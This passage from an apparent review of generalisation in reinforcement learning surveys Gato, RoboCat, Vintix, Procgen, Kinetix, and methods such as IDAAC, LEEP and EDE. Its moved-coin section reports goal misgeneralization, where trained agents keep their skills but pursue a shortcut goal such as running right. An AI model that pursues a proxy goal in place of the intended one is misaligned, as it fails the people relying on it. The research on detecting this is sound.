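Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on five held-out games, including Pong and Space Invaders, with 1% of the recorded play for each. It beat every other method they tried, but they did not test the same kind of network trained from scratch, so part of its lead may come from the method rather than the earlier games. CQL, a standard algorithm for learning from recordings, gives a fairer comparison because they trained it both with and without the 41 earlier games, and it did better with them.

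This is stronger evidence for transfer within Atari than the single game of Boxing is against it, though the two experiments also used different methods and data. Larger versions of the main network also did better after fine-tuning, which is consistent with the argument from scale. But the network trained only on Atari games, which all have the same screen format and the same 18 possible actions, so the experiment cannot support the broader claim made for Gato.

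### RoboCat and more robot data

After Gato, DeepMind narrowed the range of domains. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) used Gato's basic design but trained the agent only on robot arms, simulated and real. The agent sees an image of the finished task and has to reproduce that result. The full version trained on 240 tasks, such as stacking, lifting and fitting gears onto pegs. Images from Atari and other domains were used only to train a separate network that compresses images.

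RoboCat also produced some of its own training data. The researchers fine-tuned an early version on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations of a new task, let it practise on the robot, and added the recordings to the data for the next version. In a smaller test on four tasks, a network trained with these extra recordings did better on all four than one trained only on the human demonstrations. People still had to set up the tasks and supply the first demonstrations, but the robots could then collect much of the data themselves.

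To measure the effect of breadth, Bousmalis and colleagues compared the full agent with a version trained only on a limited set of structure-building tasks. The full agent did better on the limited version's own training tasks, so the extra tasks had not weakened the old skills. In Gato, by contrast, training on other domains seems to have weakened Atari play. The full agent also learned held-out tasks better when the researchers fine-tuned both agents. For instance, training on lifting real fruit and vegetables helped it learn to put fruit into a bowl and take fruit out. These gains came from similar tasks, though, and the full agent had more data as well as more variety.

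Even the limited version learned to stack blue on green with 88% success after 500 demonstrations, compared with Gato's 60%. The comparison is not quite equal, because Gato had extra simulated demonstrations of the new task but had not seen the test blocks in its original training, and RoboCat processed images differently. Neither kind of breadth helped much on a standard benchmark of five sets of blocks, where the agents had trained on the shapes in the test. RoboCat averaged 80%, Gato 78%, and a specialist trained only for stacking 79%.

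The hardest test used a robot arm with a three-fingered hand, which needed 14 control signals, twice as many as the seven-signal arms used in training. The limited version could not use the new hand without practice. After fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations, the full agent lifted a gear in 86% of its attempts, while networks pretrained only on images did very poorly, so RoboCat's experience with other arms seems to have helped it control the new one. The new arm could count as a new domain, but the task was still to pick up an object on a table.

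Sharing data between agents with different controls can also help in a much simpler setting. In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) pooled recordings from six agents in BabyAI's grid world, some of which could make moves that others could not, such as stepping diagonally. One network planned what the agent should see next, and a separate small network for each agent chose the action that would produce that view. Pooling improved task completion by up to 42% compared with training on one agent's recordings. However, the method also used a language model to encode the instructions. All the data came from the same kind of grid world, so the benefit again came from similar tasks.

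### Training across domains in 2025 and 2026

Unlike many newer generalist agents, *Vintix* and its successor do not build on language models, which bring in knowledge from human writing. They also address the complaint about rewards, because they can use the rewards they receive to adapt in context.

The first *Vintix* network had 300 million parameters and trained on tasks from four domains: moving simulated bodies, using a robot arm, handling objects with robot hands and running an industrial process. It coped well when the researchers changed the gravity or the thickness of the surrounding fluid, although it took longer to adapt. It did less well on new tasks, where two of its better results were 47% of the demonstrator's score for unlocking a door and 31% for opening a door inward. The network trained on all four domains together, so we can't tell from these results whether training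 on the other domains helped.

The successor was much more capable. Polubarov and colleagues trained a network with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in ten domains, including new ones such as driving and the heating and cooling of buildings. They used a form of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the method that had failed to adapt in the XLand-MiniGrid experiments. They tested the network on 46 held-out tasks from the same ten domains, giving it a sample of expert play to learn from. It reached at least 78% of the demonstrator's performance in four domains, and matched or slightly exceeded the demonstrator in two of them, driving and the control of physical systems.

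The network did about as well without any expert play in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were Meta-World and the robot hands, where the held-out tasks required new kinds of manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledged that the network still explored poorly on its own. This weakness limits the result's support for the idea of a general learner, since an agent in a new environment may have no expert to copy.

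A comparison of the two networks suggests that training on other domains might have helped. Both trained on 45 Meta-World tasks and 15 tasks with robot hands, with about the same amount of data for each. With expert play to learn from, the newer network scored 63% higher on held-out Meta-World tasks and 17% higher on held-out robot-hand tasks. More tasks from the same domain cannot explain those gains. But the newer network was three times as large and used a different learning method, and the researchers had changed how they set up the Meta-World tests. Any of these could explain the improvement.

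The design also limits how general the network can be. Each group of tasks with the same observations and actions has its own input and output layers, and the groups share only the middle of the network. A new domain would have no such layers, so the network could not act in it without further training. Polubarov and colleagues list transfer to entirely new domains as an unsolved problem.

A defender of this approach can reply that researchers have not yet tried it at the necessary scale. The newer network had less than one token of training data per parameter, while studies of language models recommend about 20. Larger collections of recorded play might produce transfer that smaller ones do not. But to show that the other domains caused the transfer, researchers would need to train one copy of the network on a single domain and another on all ten, give both the same amount of training in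 the shared domain, and compare how well they learn that domain's held-out tasks.

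## The view that breadth helps only within the range the generator covers

Sceptics about breadth accept that agents trained on thousands of generated levels can play new levels from the same generator, but doubt that the skill goes much further. Training teaches an agent to handle whatever the generator varies, and lets it rely on anything that stays the same. The XLand agent walked into a chasm after training in worlds where it could always climb out, and earlier training on other Atari games did not help Gato learn Boxing. If the sceptics are right, ten times as many levels of the same kind will not prepare an agent for a new kind of challenge, and somebody will have to notice the challenge and build environments that contain it.

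### The moved coin

Procgen's CoinRun allows a clean test of this idea because the coin always lies at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million timesteps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles on their way to the end of the level, but they generally ran straight past the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues saw a different failure, in which an agent in an unfamiliar maze walked into walls until time ran out.

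Without a baseline, an average score can make this kind of failure look like partial understanding of the goal, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, also trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

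Langosco and colleagues also investigated what their agents had learned instead. An agent that runs to the end of a level might be moving right or heading for the wall there, so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, still moving right. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. The agent's movements and its reward predictions had both come to depend on features that the generator never changed.

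Two further experiments, in altered versions of other Procgen games, produced similar results:

- **Colour and shape.** An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials). More mazes with yellow lines could not have shown it whether colour or shape mattered.
- **Keys and chests.** An agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it did not need before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

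### Two per cent of the levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. When they did this in just 2% of levels, which is 2,000 levels in a training set of 100,000, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares helped more. A couple of thousand levels of a different kind did much more to teach the agents to look for the coin than tens of thousands of ordinary levels had.

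This supports the sceptics' main point, since the number of levels mattered much less than what varied between them. It also shows that the missing variety can be easy to add once somebody knows what it is, as the researchers did because they had chosen the shortcut themselves. In a more complicated environment, designers may not discover what their agents rely on until the agents fail.

A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) suggests that the sceptics' case is too strict. The agent trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and it learned to find coins at any position in a level, though most positions were outside the training range. Because running to the end no longer guaranteed the coin, the agent did better by looking for it, which also works in the middle of a level. The training levels had to make running to the end unreliable, but they did not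 have to include every coin position.

Agents needed more variation than this in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, agents learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, and the agents got better at finding it in the rest of the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is possibly because going to the corner still brings an agent close to the cheese when the region is small, so the shortcut keeps working. The 2% result is therefore not a general estimate of how much variation an agent needs.

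The 2023 study also tested an algorithm called ACE, which kept learning on levels with moved coins but received no information about rewards there. The ACE agent learned to pursue the coin, although it still needed access to levels of the new kind.

### Physics outside the training range

Moving the coin breaks a link that held in every training level. A change in mass or friction may be easier to handle, because an agent that has adjusted to a range of values might manage slightly larger ones. Packer and colleagues tested this in their six control problems. In the pendulum problem, the training range for length and mass was 0.75 to 1.25 times the usual value, and the extreme version used 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5 times the usual value.

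An agent succeeded in a test if it reached a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. Averaged over the six problems, agents trained with PPO succeeded in 71% of tests within the training range and 48% outside it. With A2C, another standard algorithm, the rates were 77% and 64%. Results varied widely between problems. In CartPole, the pole-balancing problem, the success rate of A2C agents fell only from 100% within the range to 94% outside it. In Hopper, which has a one-legged robot, PPO agents succeeded 86% of the time when the physics never changed, 40% within a varied training range and 10% outside it.

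These figures probably exaggerate the limits of varied training. The score for performance outside the range combines three tests, and in two of them the agents had trained only with fixed physics. Some extreme settings may also be harder for any agent, since a long, light pole is difficult to balance even with a lot of practice. The researchers picked the ranges by hand so that agents trained with fixed physics would fail at the extremes.

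Even so, performance outside the training range usually declined without collapsing. The Hopper result is a different problem, because PPO had not mastered the range it trained on. EPOpt, a method that trains mainly on the agent's worst episodes, raised PPO's average success outside the range from 48% to 59%, but it mostly failed when combined with A2C.

### Generated levels and human-designed levels

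A human designer may change many features of a level at once, including some that a generator's programmer never considered. Justesen and colleagues studied the human-designed levels of four arcade games and then wrote a generator for each game. The Frogs generator makes each row a road, a river or forest, then adds cars and floating logs. The Zelda generator builds a maze with a key, a door and enemies. The Solarfox generator repeats a pattern of gems across the level, and the Boulderdash generator carves a cave with gems and enemies.

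Each generator has a difficulty setting from 0 to 1. Higher settings add dangers and things to collect, make the layout more complex and, in Frogs and Boulderdash, enlarge the area where the player can move. Some agents trained at a fixed difficulty. For others, the setting started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss.

The adjustable setting was essential in Frogs, where agents trained only at the highest difficulty never won on hard levels. It made results worse in Boulderdash, because the agents never got past a difficulty of about 0.2 and so practised only on easy levels. For each game, the table shows the agents' total score under the better training method as a share of the maximum, calculated from the published scores.

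| Game | Hardest generated levels | Five human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

Justesen and colleagues checked how well their generators had imitated the human designers by producing 1,000 hard levels for each game and using a statistical method to plot similar levels close together. In Boulderdash, all five human-designed levels were far from the generated ones, probably because the designers had used a fixed amount of open space while the generator made irregular caves. In Frogs, one human-designed level had a river on the player's starting row, which the generator could not produce.

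Similarity on these plots did not predict the scores very well, though. The other four Frogs levels were close to a group of generated levels, yet the agents lost every game on them, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The human-designed Zelda levels also fell among the generated ones, but the agents' share of the maximum on them was less than half their share on the generated levels. The good Solarfox result came from a single training run. Each generator belonged to a different game, so some of the differences in the table may come from the games themselves.

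One comparison within Zelda avoids that problem. After 60 million steps of training on four human-designed levels, agents averaged 1.91 points out of 8 on a fifth. Agents trained equally long on unlimited generated levels averaged 0.96 at best. Both scores are low and there was only one test level, but training on the four human-designed levels apparently prepared agents for it better than training on unlimited generated ones.

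### Why new seeds are a weak test

Kirk and colleagues argue that the usual test, which runs agents on held-out seeds, cannot reveal most of these failures. It can detect memorisation, but not which features an agent relies on. In CoinRun, an agent that looks for the coin and one that runs right can both have a generalisation gap of zero, and testing them on more seeds would not distinguish them.

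The survey ranks new situations by how hard they are likely to be. Values between those the agent has seen should be easiest, followed by new combinations of familiar features, numbers outside the training range, and finally entirely new categories, such as an unfamiliar kind of object. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard agent to respond correctly to values it has never seen. They think the agent would need help such as knowledge from related environments, suitable assumptions built into its network, or a way to adapt during the test. The main XLand test was fairly easy by this ranking, because its held-out games were new combinations of familiar predicates.

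Kirk and colleagues still consider procedural generation necessary for producing enough variety, but they recommend generators with adjustable features. In MiniHack, for example, a researcher can specify parts of a level and let the program fill in the rest. The researcher can then change one feature and see whether the agent depended on it, as in the moved-coin experiment. They also regard testing on held-out seeds as a clear improvement on testing agents in their training environment, and think all of reinforcement learning should adopt at least that standard.

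### Held-out tasks for a robot arm

*Meta-World* (2019) introduced a test with new tasks instead of new seeds. Its 50 robot-arm tasks include closing a door and pulling a lever. As *Meta-World+* (2025) explains, an agent trains on 10 tasks in ML10, or 45 in ML45, and then has to adapt to five others. The arm and its controls stay the same, and the designers chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks in structure.

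Even this limited change can be very difficult. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) tested MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which an agent can learn a new task quickly. The agent succeeded in 21.0% of attempts at its training tasks and 13.2% at the held-out ones:

| Held-out task | Success | Related training task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
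| Close a door | 42% | Open a door | 80% |
| Sweep an object into a target | 20% | Sweep an object | 25% |
| Open a drawer | 4% | Close a drawer | 55% |
| Put an object on a shelf | 0% | None named | |
| Pull a lever | 0% | None named | |

The results for closing a door and sweeping fit the view that agents transfer skills only to similar tasks. Practice at closing a drawer hardly helped the agent open it, which shows that similarity can be hard to judge. However, an agent that fails at nearly four-fifths of its attempts in training has little skill to transfer, so these scores are weak evidence about breadth. MAML dates from 2017, and newer methods may do better.

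Researchers still use the benchmark. *METTA* (2026) proposes a method for adapting at test time and evaluates it on ML10 and ML45. In these tests the agent is told where its goal is, so it mainly has to work out what kind of task it faces.

### Random physics puzzles

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built a single generator that comes close to preparing an agent for walking, balancing and pinball. One generator should not be able to do this if every new kind of challenge needs its own environments. Every Kinetix level is a two-dimensional scene made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The agent controls the thrusters and the motors in the joints, and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Under this same rule, a level can be a walking robot, a moon landing or a pinball table, depending on how the parts fit together.

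The generator puts parts together at random. It ensures that each level has one green shape, one blue shape and something to control, and it rejects levels that solve themselves if the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining levels are impossible or too easy, so Matthews and colleagues used a curriculum that scores each level by its learnability:

$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. It is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. The program regularly tests the agent on 12,288 random levels and selects the 1,024 with the highest learnability for training. Without this selection, agents trained on the largest random levels did worse on the hand-designed levels than random play did.

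After training agents on random levels for 5 billion steps, Matthews and colleagues tested them on hand-designed levels from a set of 74 kept out of training. Agents trained on small levels solved most of the small hand-designed levels on their first attempts. Agents trained on medium levels solved fewer, and progress on large levels was slow and uneven.

In a separate test, the blue shape was out of reach at the top of the scene, so the best an agent could do was move directly underneath it. An agent trained on random medium levels did this very well with a car and a body driven by thrusters, and slightly less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly assembled bodies, it moved towards the target more often than chance, but less reliably than with the other three. Memorised solutions could not explain this, so the agent had learned something about how to move an unfamiliar body.

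Matthews and colleagues also fine-tuned the same agent separately on each large hand-designed level, which usually worked better than training from scratch. The general agent had failed at difficult versions of two standard tasks, Hopper and Walker, but became competent at both after fine-tuning, while agents trained from scratch could not finish them consistently. However, in a level with a thruster and large obstacles, the earlier training slowed learning.

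General training can help an agent find a reward that it would otherwise miss, as it did on the Car-Ramp level. To jump a gap in this level, a car first has to drive away from its target and build up speed. Kinetix gives agents a small extra reward for approaching the target and a penalty for moving away, so an agent that has not yet found the solution learns to drive toward the target instead. Agents trained from scratch on Car-Ramp never reached the target in 1 billion steps. An agent trained on large random levels reached it about 5% of the time without having seen the level, and a little fine-tuning made it reliable. This result comes from one general agent, and Matthews and colleagues found this kind of benefit on only 2 of the 74 levels.

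Kinetix does not refute the sceptics' central claim that breadth helps only within the generator's range, because its generator could in principle have produced every hand-designed level. The physics, the colours and the goal never change, and the agent receives an exact list of every object's position, speed and other properties. Nobody tested what the agent would do if, for example, it had to avoid the blue shape.

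Kinetix weakens the practical conclusion that every new challenge needs new environments. Training on levels from one generator prepared agents for many tasks that researchers had previously built one at a time, and nobody had to design a training level for each. A task can also be within the generator's range even if the generator would almost never produce it. Random assembly is very unlikely to produce a working two-legged walker, so an agent that learns to control one is using experience from quite different levels. How much that experience helps probably depends on what the generator produces often. On one medium level, performance got worse as training continued, which Matthews and colleagues thought might reflect a bias in the training levels.

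Researchers have since used Kinetix to study other questions. *DeepPHY* (2025) included it in a test of physical reasoning for models that process images and text. Seth and colleagues found that too much variety hampered continual learning in Kinetix, as it had in their grid world. Polubarov and colleagues included Kinetix among their ten domains, but they had agents to supply demonstrations only for the hand-designed levels. They trained on most of those levels and held out six, including a walker, a moon landing and a pinball table, so their test measures transfer from some human-designed levels to others.

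## The view that better learning methods reduce the breadth needed

If agents learn only what their generator varies, researchers can build better generators or improve the learner so that it gets more general skill from the same levels. People who favour improving the learner argue that a figure such as "4,000 levels for CoinRun" depends on the learner as well as the game. Most of the early figures came from PPO agents with fairly small networks, so they probably overstate how much breadth general skill needs.

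In the CoinRun experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, using a larger network helped about as much as training on eight times as many levels. The larger network solved 90.9% of held-out levels after training on 2,000 levels, about as many as the smaller network solved (90.0%) after training on a new level in every episode. When the larger network trained on more than 2,000 levels, the smaller one could not have matched it with any number of levels.

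### Why a perfect training policy can fail on new levels

Standard methods look for the policy that earns the most reward in the training levels. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued that this is the wrong target when training levels are few, even if the test levels come from the same generator. They imagined a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it can read every training zoo's map perfectly, so training favours the map and gives the robot no reason to keep looking through windows. The map of a new zoo also shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

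They then built a small game to test the idea. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it from ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess costs 1 point, and the agent has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. Suppose it has learned all its training pictures perfectly but recognises only 90% of new ones. Its score then depends on what it does after a wrong guess:

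| After a wrong first guess, the agent | Wrong guesses on such a picture | Average score over all new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| repeats the same guess | 20 | −2.0 |
| picks any of the ten labels at random | 8.8 | −0.88 |
| tries each remaining label once, in random order | 5 | −0.5 |

All three agents score a perfect zero in training because their first guesses there are always right, so training gives no reason to prefer the third agent to the first. To score −0.5 on new pictures, the agent that repeats itself would have to recognise 97.5% of them, which would normally take many more training pictures. In the actual experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. It repeated its wrong guesses and did worse on new pictures than versions that guessed at random or tried the labels from most to least likely.

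The picture determines the label, so nothing in this game is hidden. But many labelling rules fit the agent's limited training, and it cannot tell which is correct. For the agent, a new picture is like a game in which somebody has secretly picked one of those rules. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, a partly observed decision problem in which the hidden fact is something the agent has not learned. Similarly, an agent in a new maze may see every wall and still be unsure which way to go.

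In a partly observed game, the best policy usually needs memory, so that the agent can learn from its failures. An agent without memory often does best by choosing at random, with suitable probabilities. In the picture game, those probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(y \mid x)}$$

where p is the chance that label y is right for picture x, given the training data. If a picture is 90% likely to be a shirt and 10% likely to be a coat, the agent should guess "shirt" three times in four. With no time limit, it would then make 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it guessed "shirt" nine times in ten.

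When an agent doesn't know which game it is playing, the best action is sometimes one that wouldn't be best in any of the possible games. Suppose two games are equally likely. One action earns 1 point in the first game and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and doing nothing earns zero. Each of the first two actions loses half a point on average, so the agent should do nothing, even though it could earn 1 point in either game if it knew which one it was playing.

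This account fits the result in Miner, where Keshari's agents did far better when they sampled their actions than when they always took the most likely one. Keshari thought the agents that always took the most likely action might be repeating a failed route, but did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, however, always taking the most likely action was better in all six runs, with an average held-out score of 25.8 compared with 22.9 for sampling. Randomness therefore does not always help, and Ghosh and colleagues proved that adding it without regard to what the agent is unsure about can fail badly.

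"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" proposes an algorithm, LEEP, that adds randomness mainly where the agent is unsure. LEEP trains four PPO policies, each on its own random sample of the 200 training levels. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these to add up to 1. With only two policies and two actions, for example, if one policy gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives "right" 0.8, the combined policy goes left 53% of the time. If both give "left" 0.9, it goes left 90% of the time. During training, a penalty keeps each policy close to the combined one.

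Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which PPO was known to overfit badly. LEEP clearly beat PPO on held-out levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's held-out score fell during training to below that of an untrained agent, while LEEP's did not decline. Four policies trained without the penalty also beat PPO, but by less than LEEP did, so part of the gain came from using several policies.

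### Regularization and noise in CoinRun

Other remedies came from supervised learning, where researchers had long used regularization, a group of methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues tried several of them on a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels:

- **L2 regularization** penalises large weights.
- **Dropout** switches off some of the network's units at random during training. Switching off 10% worked best.
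- **Batch normalization** rescales the signals inside the network, using averages over a batch of training data.
- **Data augmentation** changes the picture without changing the right action, in this case by covering random rectangles of the screen with random colours.

All four methods raised scores on held-out levels, though dropout helped less than L2 regularization. Combining the three methods other than dropout worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, which suggested to the researchers that the three were correcting much the same problem.

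Adding noise to the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of its actions with random ones or gave it a larger reward for varied choices. Ghosh's argument is one possible explanation, and another is that a noisy agent visits more of each level. The comparison with L2 regularization is uneven, however, because the noisy agents trained for 512 million timesteps and the L2 agents for 256 million.

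Cobbe and colleagues published these gains as graphs, but their table for agents without regularization allows a rough comparison with the effect of adding levels. Going from 500 to 1,000 levels added about five percentage points, as did going from 1,000 to 2,000. A method that adds five points at 500 levels therefore helps about as much as 500 more levels.

### Larger networks in Procgen

In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 hard levels of each game, using four networks. Three had the same design but different widths, the middle one with about four times as many weights as the narrowest and the widest with about sixteen times as many. The fourth was the small network from earlier Atari research. Wider networks did better on held-out levels, by much more in some games than in others, and the small network learned almost nothing.

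All the agents trained for 200 million timesteps, so the wider networks also used much more computation. That may be worthwhile when computing power is cheaper than designing environments. In CoinRun, the researchers had also tried a still larger network, which improved on the other two, and found diminishing returns beyond that size.

### Separating the policy from the value estimate

PPO agents usually use one network to learn both a policy and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argued in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing a network encourages memorisation, because a good value estimate requires information about the level that a good policy does not.

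Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps to reach a mushroom worth 10 points. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, and the correct first move in both is to go right. But a PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.1%, so the correct value estimates at the start are about 9.76 and 9.51. Nothing useful on the first screen separates the two levels, but the shorter one has a black background and the longer one a blue background. The network can improve its value estimate by linking black with a quick finish, and the policy then has to use features that track the background.

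Simply using separate networks for the policy and the value estimate fails, because the policy network learns useful features partly from estimating value. Raileanu and Fergus instead trained the policy network to predict each action's advantage, meaning how much more reward it would bring than the agent's usual behaviour, and used a separate network to estimate value. The advantage depends less on a level's length than the value does, since moving right is equally good in short and long levels. The full method, IDAAC, also trains a third network to tell which of two screens came first in an episode, and trains the policy network to make this impossible. This discourages the policy from tracking how much of the level is left.

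Raileanu and Fergus compared IDAAC with other methods on the easy setting of all sixteen games. Every agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs per method. They reported each score relative to PPO. The last two columns of the table convert their individual game scores to Cobbe and colleagues' scale, where 0% is roughly what an agent achieves with the screen blanked out and 100% is about the best possible score.

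| Method | Main change | Held-out score (PPO = 100) | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 100 | 52% | 31% |
| Mixreg | trains on mixtures of screens | 115 | 49% | 37% |
| UCB-DrAC | data augmentation | 140 | 56% | 39% |
| PPG | learns policy and value in partly separate phases | 152 | 74% | 45% |
| IDAAC | separate networks for policy and value | 164 | 63% | 50% |

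Without its third network, IDAAC scored 162, so nearly all of its gain came from separating policy and value. Simpler variants did worse in both training and testing. One used two networks but kept the value estimate in the policy network, and another predicted the advantage but kept a single network.

Two older regularization methods did badly across the suite. One that injects noise into the network scored 103, and one that passes the screen through a random filter scored 78. Both used settings that had worked best in CoinRun, so a method's results in one game may not carry over to others.

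The gain also varied widely between games. IDAAC's score was five times PPO's in BigFish and more than four times PPO's in Plunder. Over the other fourteen games, its scores were about a third higher on average. In CoinRun, the average score rose from 8.6 with PPO to 9.4 with IDAAC out of a possible 10, or from about 86% of levels solved to 94%. On the original CoinRun curve for the larger network, the same improvement required raising the number of training levels from about 1,100 to about 3,100. If the curve for the easy Procgen version has a similar shape, IDAAC improved the score about as much as training on nearly three times as many levels would have. This is only a rough estimate because the two versions differ.

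### Exploring more than the training levels require

The agent's own choices determine what it sees in each level. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents miss much of the variety already present in their training levels because they stop exploring once they can earn the reward. (This is a different Jiang from the first author of *Prioritized Level Replay*.)

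They demonstrated this in a grid of 5 by 5 squares. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach another corner along the same edge. In the test it starts from a third corner. One agent usually takes the action it currently rates highest and sometimes acts at random. The other picks the action with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where Q is its estimate of the reward from taking action a in square s, N is the number of times it has tried that action there, t is the total number of steps so far and c sets the strength of the bonus. Actions that it has rarely tried get a large bonus, so it eventually explores the whole grid.

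Both agents learned the shortest route in training. From the new corner, the second agent reliably found the best route and the first often did not, even when it acted at random 90% of the time. Both agents stored a separate number for every square and action, without a neural network, so better visual features cannot explain the difference. Better exploration is one possible remedy, but an algorithm that learns from whole episodes instead of single steps also did better than the first agent, even though it explored in a fairly simple way.

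For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues built EDE, which adds this kind of exploration to QR-DQN, a relative of DQN. Visit counts help little when almost every screen is new, so EDE trains several value estimates and gives a bonus to actions on which they disagree. Over five runs of each game on the easy setting, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN. However, QR-DQN was a weak starting point. EDE's average score was about the same as IDAAC's, so the two methods improved on the PPO baseline by similar amounts. EDE also ran about 2.4 times slower than QR-DQN.

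### Learned world models

An agent with a world model learns to predict how its actions will change the game, and can use the predictions to plan. This could reduce the breadth it needs, because learning to predict gives it something to learn from at every step, even when rewards are rare, and planning may let it work out what to do in an unfamiliar position. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to procedurally generated environments in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*.

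Jiang and colleagues report scores in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. After a million steps, DreamerV2, which learns a world model, scored 10.0%, clearly better than PPO's 4.6%. EDE, which has no world model but explores better, did at least as well as DreamerV2, scoring 11.7%. Because the supply of worlds is unlimited, the test measures how quickly an agent learns but doesn't show how many levels it needs.

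*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains a world model on a million recorded steps from only 200 levels of each Procgen game, then tests on new levels. The recordings include expert play, so the paper's scores would not be comparable with those of agents that learn only from their own play.

### The 2020 Procgen competition

A competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference tested many methods under the same limits. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report that 545 people registered and the organisers evaluated 4,805 entries. Teams submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it on the sixteen public games and four secret ones. Each agent could train for at most 8 million steps and two hours on a single graphics chip.

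The ten finalists competed in two tracks. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game in one track and on unlimited levels in the other. The organisers tested agents from both tracks on 1,000 random levels and scored them on a scale where 1 is approximately the best possible result.

| Entry | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|
| TRI, the winner | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL, second with 200 levels | 0.529 | 0.670 |
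| Organisers' PPO baseline | 0.200 | 0.370 |

Nine of the ten finalists scored higher with 200 levels than the baseline did with unlimited levels, and the tenth equalled it. With so little training, better methods raised scores more than unlimited levels did. The baseline might have caught up with longer training, since standard PPO runs on the easy setting are about three times as long. The best entries still benefited from breadth, and the winner scored about a fifth lower when it had only 200 levels.

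These scores came from fairly standard methods. MSRL used PPO with L2 regularization and carefully tuned the network size and other training settings. Some of the early PPO results may therefore reflect poor settings as well as a poor algorithm. TRI used PPG and found that randomly shifting the image was the most consistently useful data augmentation. MSRL found no benefit from augmentation, batch normalization or dropout, although the first two had clearly helped in CoinRun. A method's value seems to depend on the game and on what else the agent uses.

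Team Gamma ran into the problem that Ghosh and colleagues had described. When its agent always took the most likely action, it got stuck wherever a wrong action left the game unchanged. Fully random sampling led to too many early deaths, so the team reduced the randomness without removing it.

### The gap that remains with 200 levels

On the common scale, IDAAC reduced the difference between training and held-out scores from about 22 percentage points to 13. Some of that reduction came from lower training scores. In Maze, IDAAC memorised fewer training mazes than PPO, scoring 6.4 on them to PPO's 9.1, but it was hardly better at solving new ones, scoring 5.6 to PPO's 5.5.

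Heist shows the same limit, as IDAAC scored 3.5 on held-out levels, no better than an agent playing with the screen blanked out. For games like these, better methods had not yet removed the need for more levels. Agents playing standard mazes had needed tens of thousands of levels.

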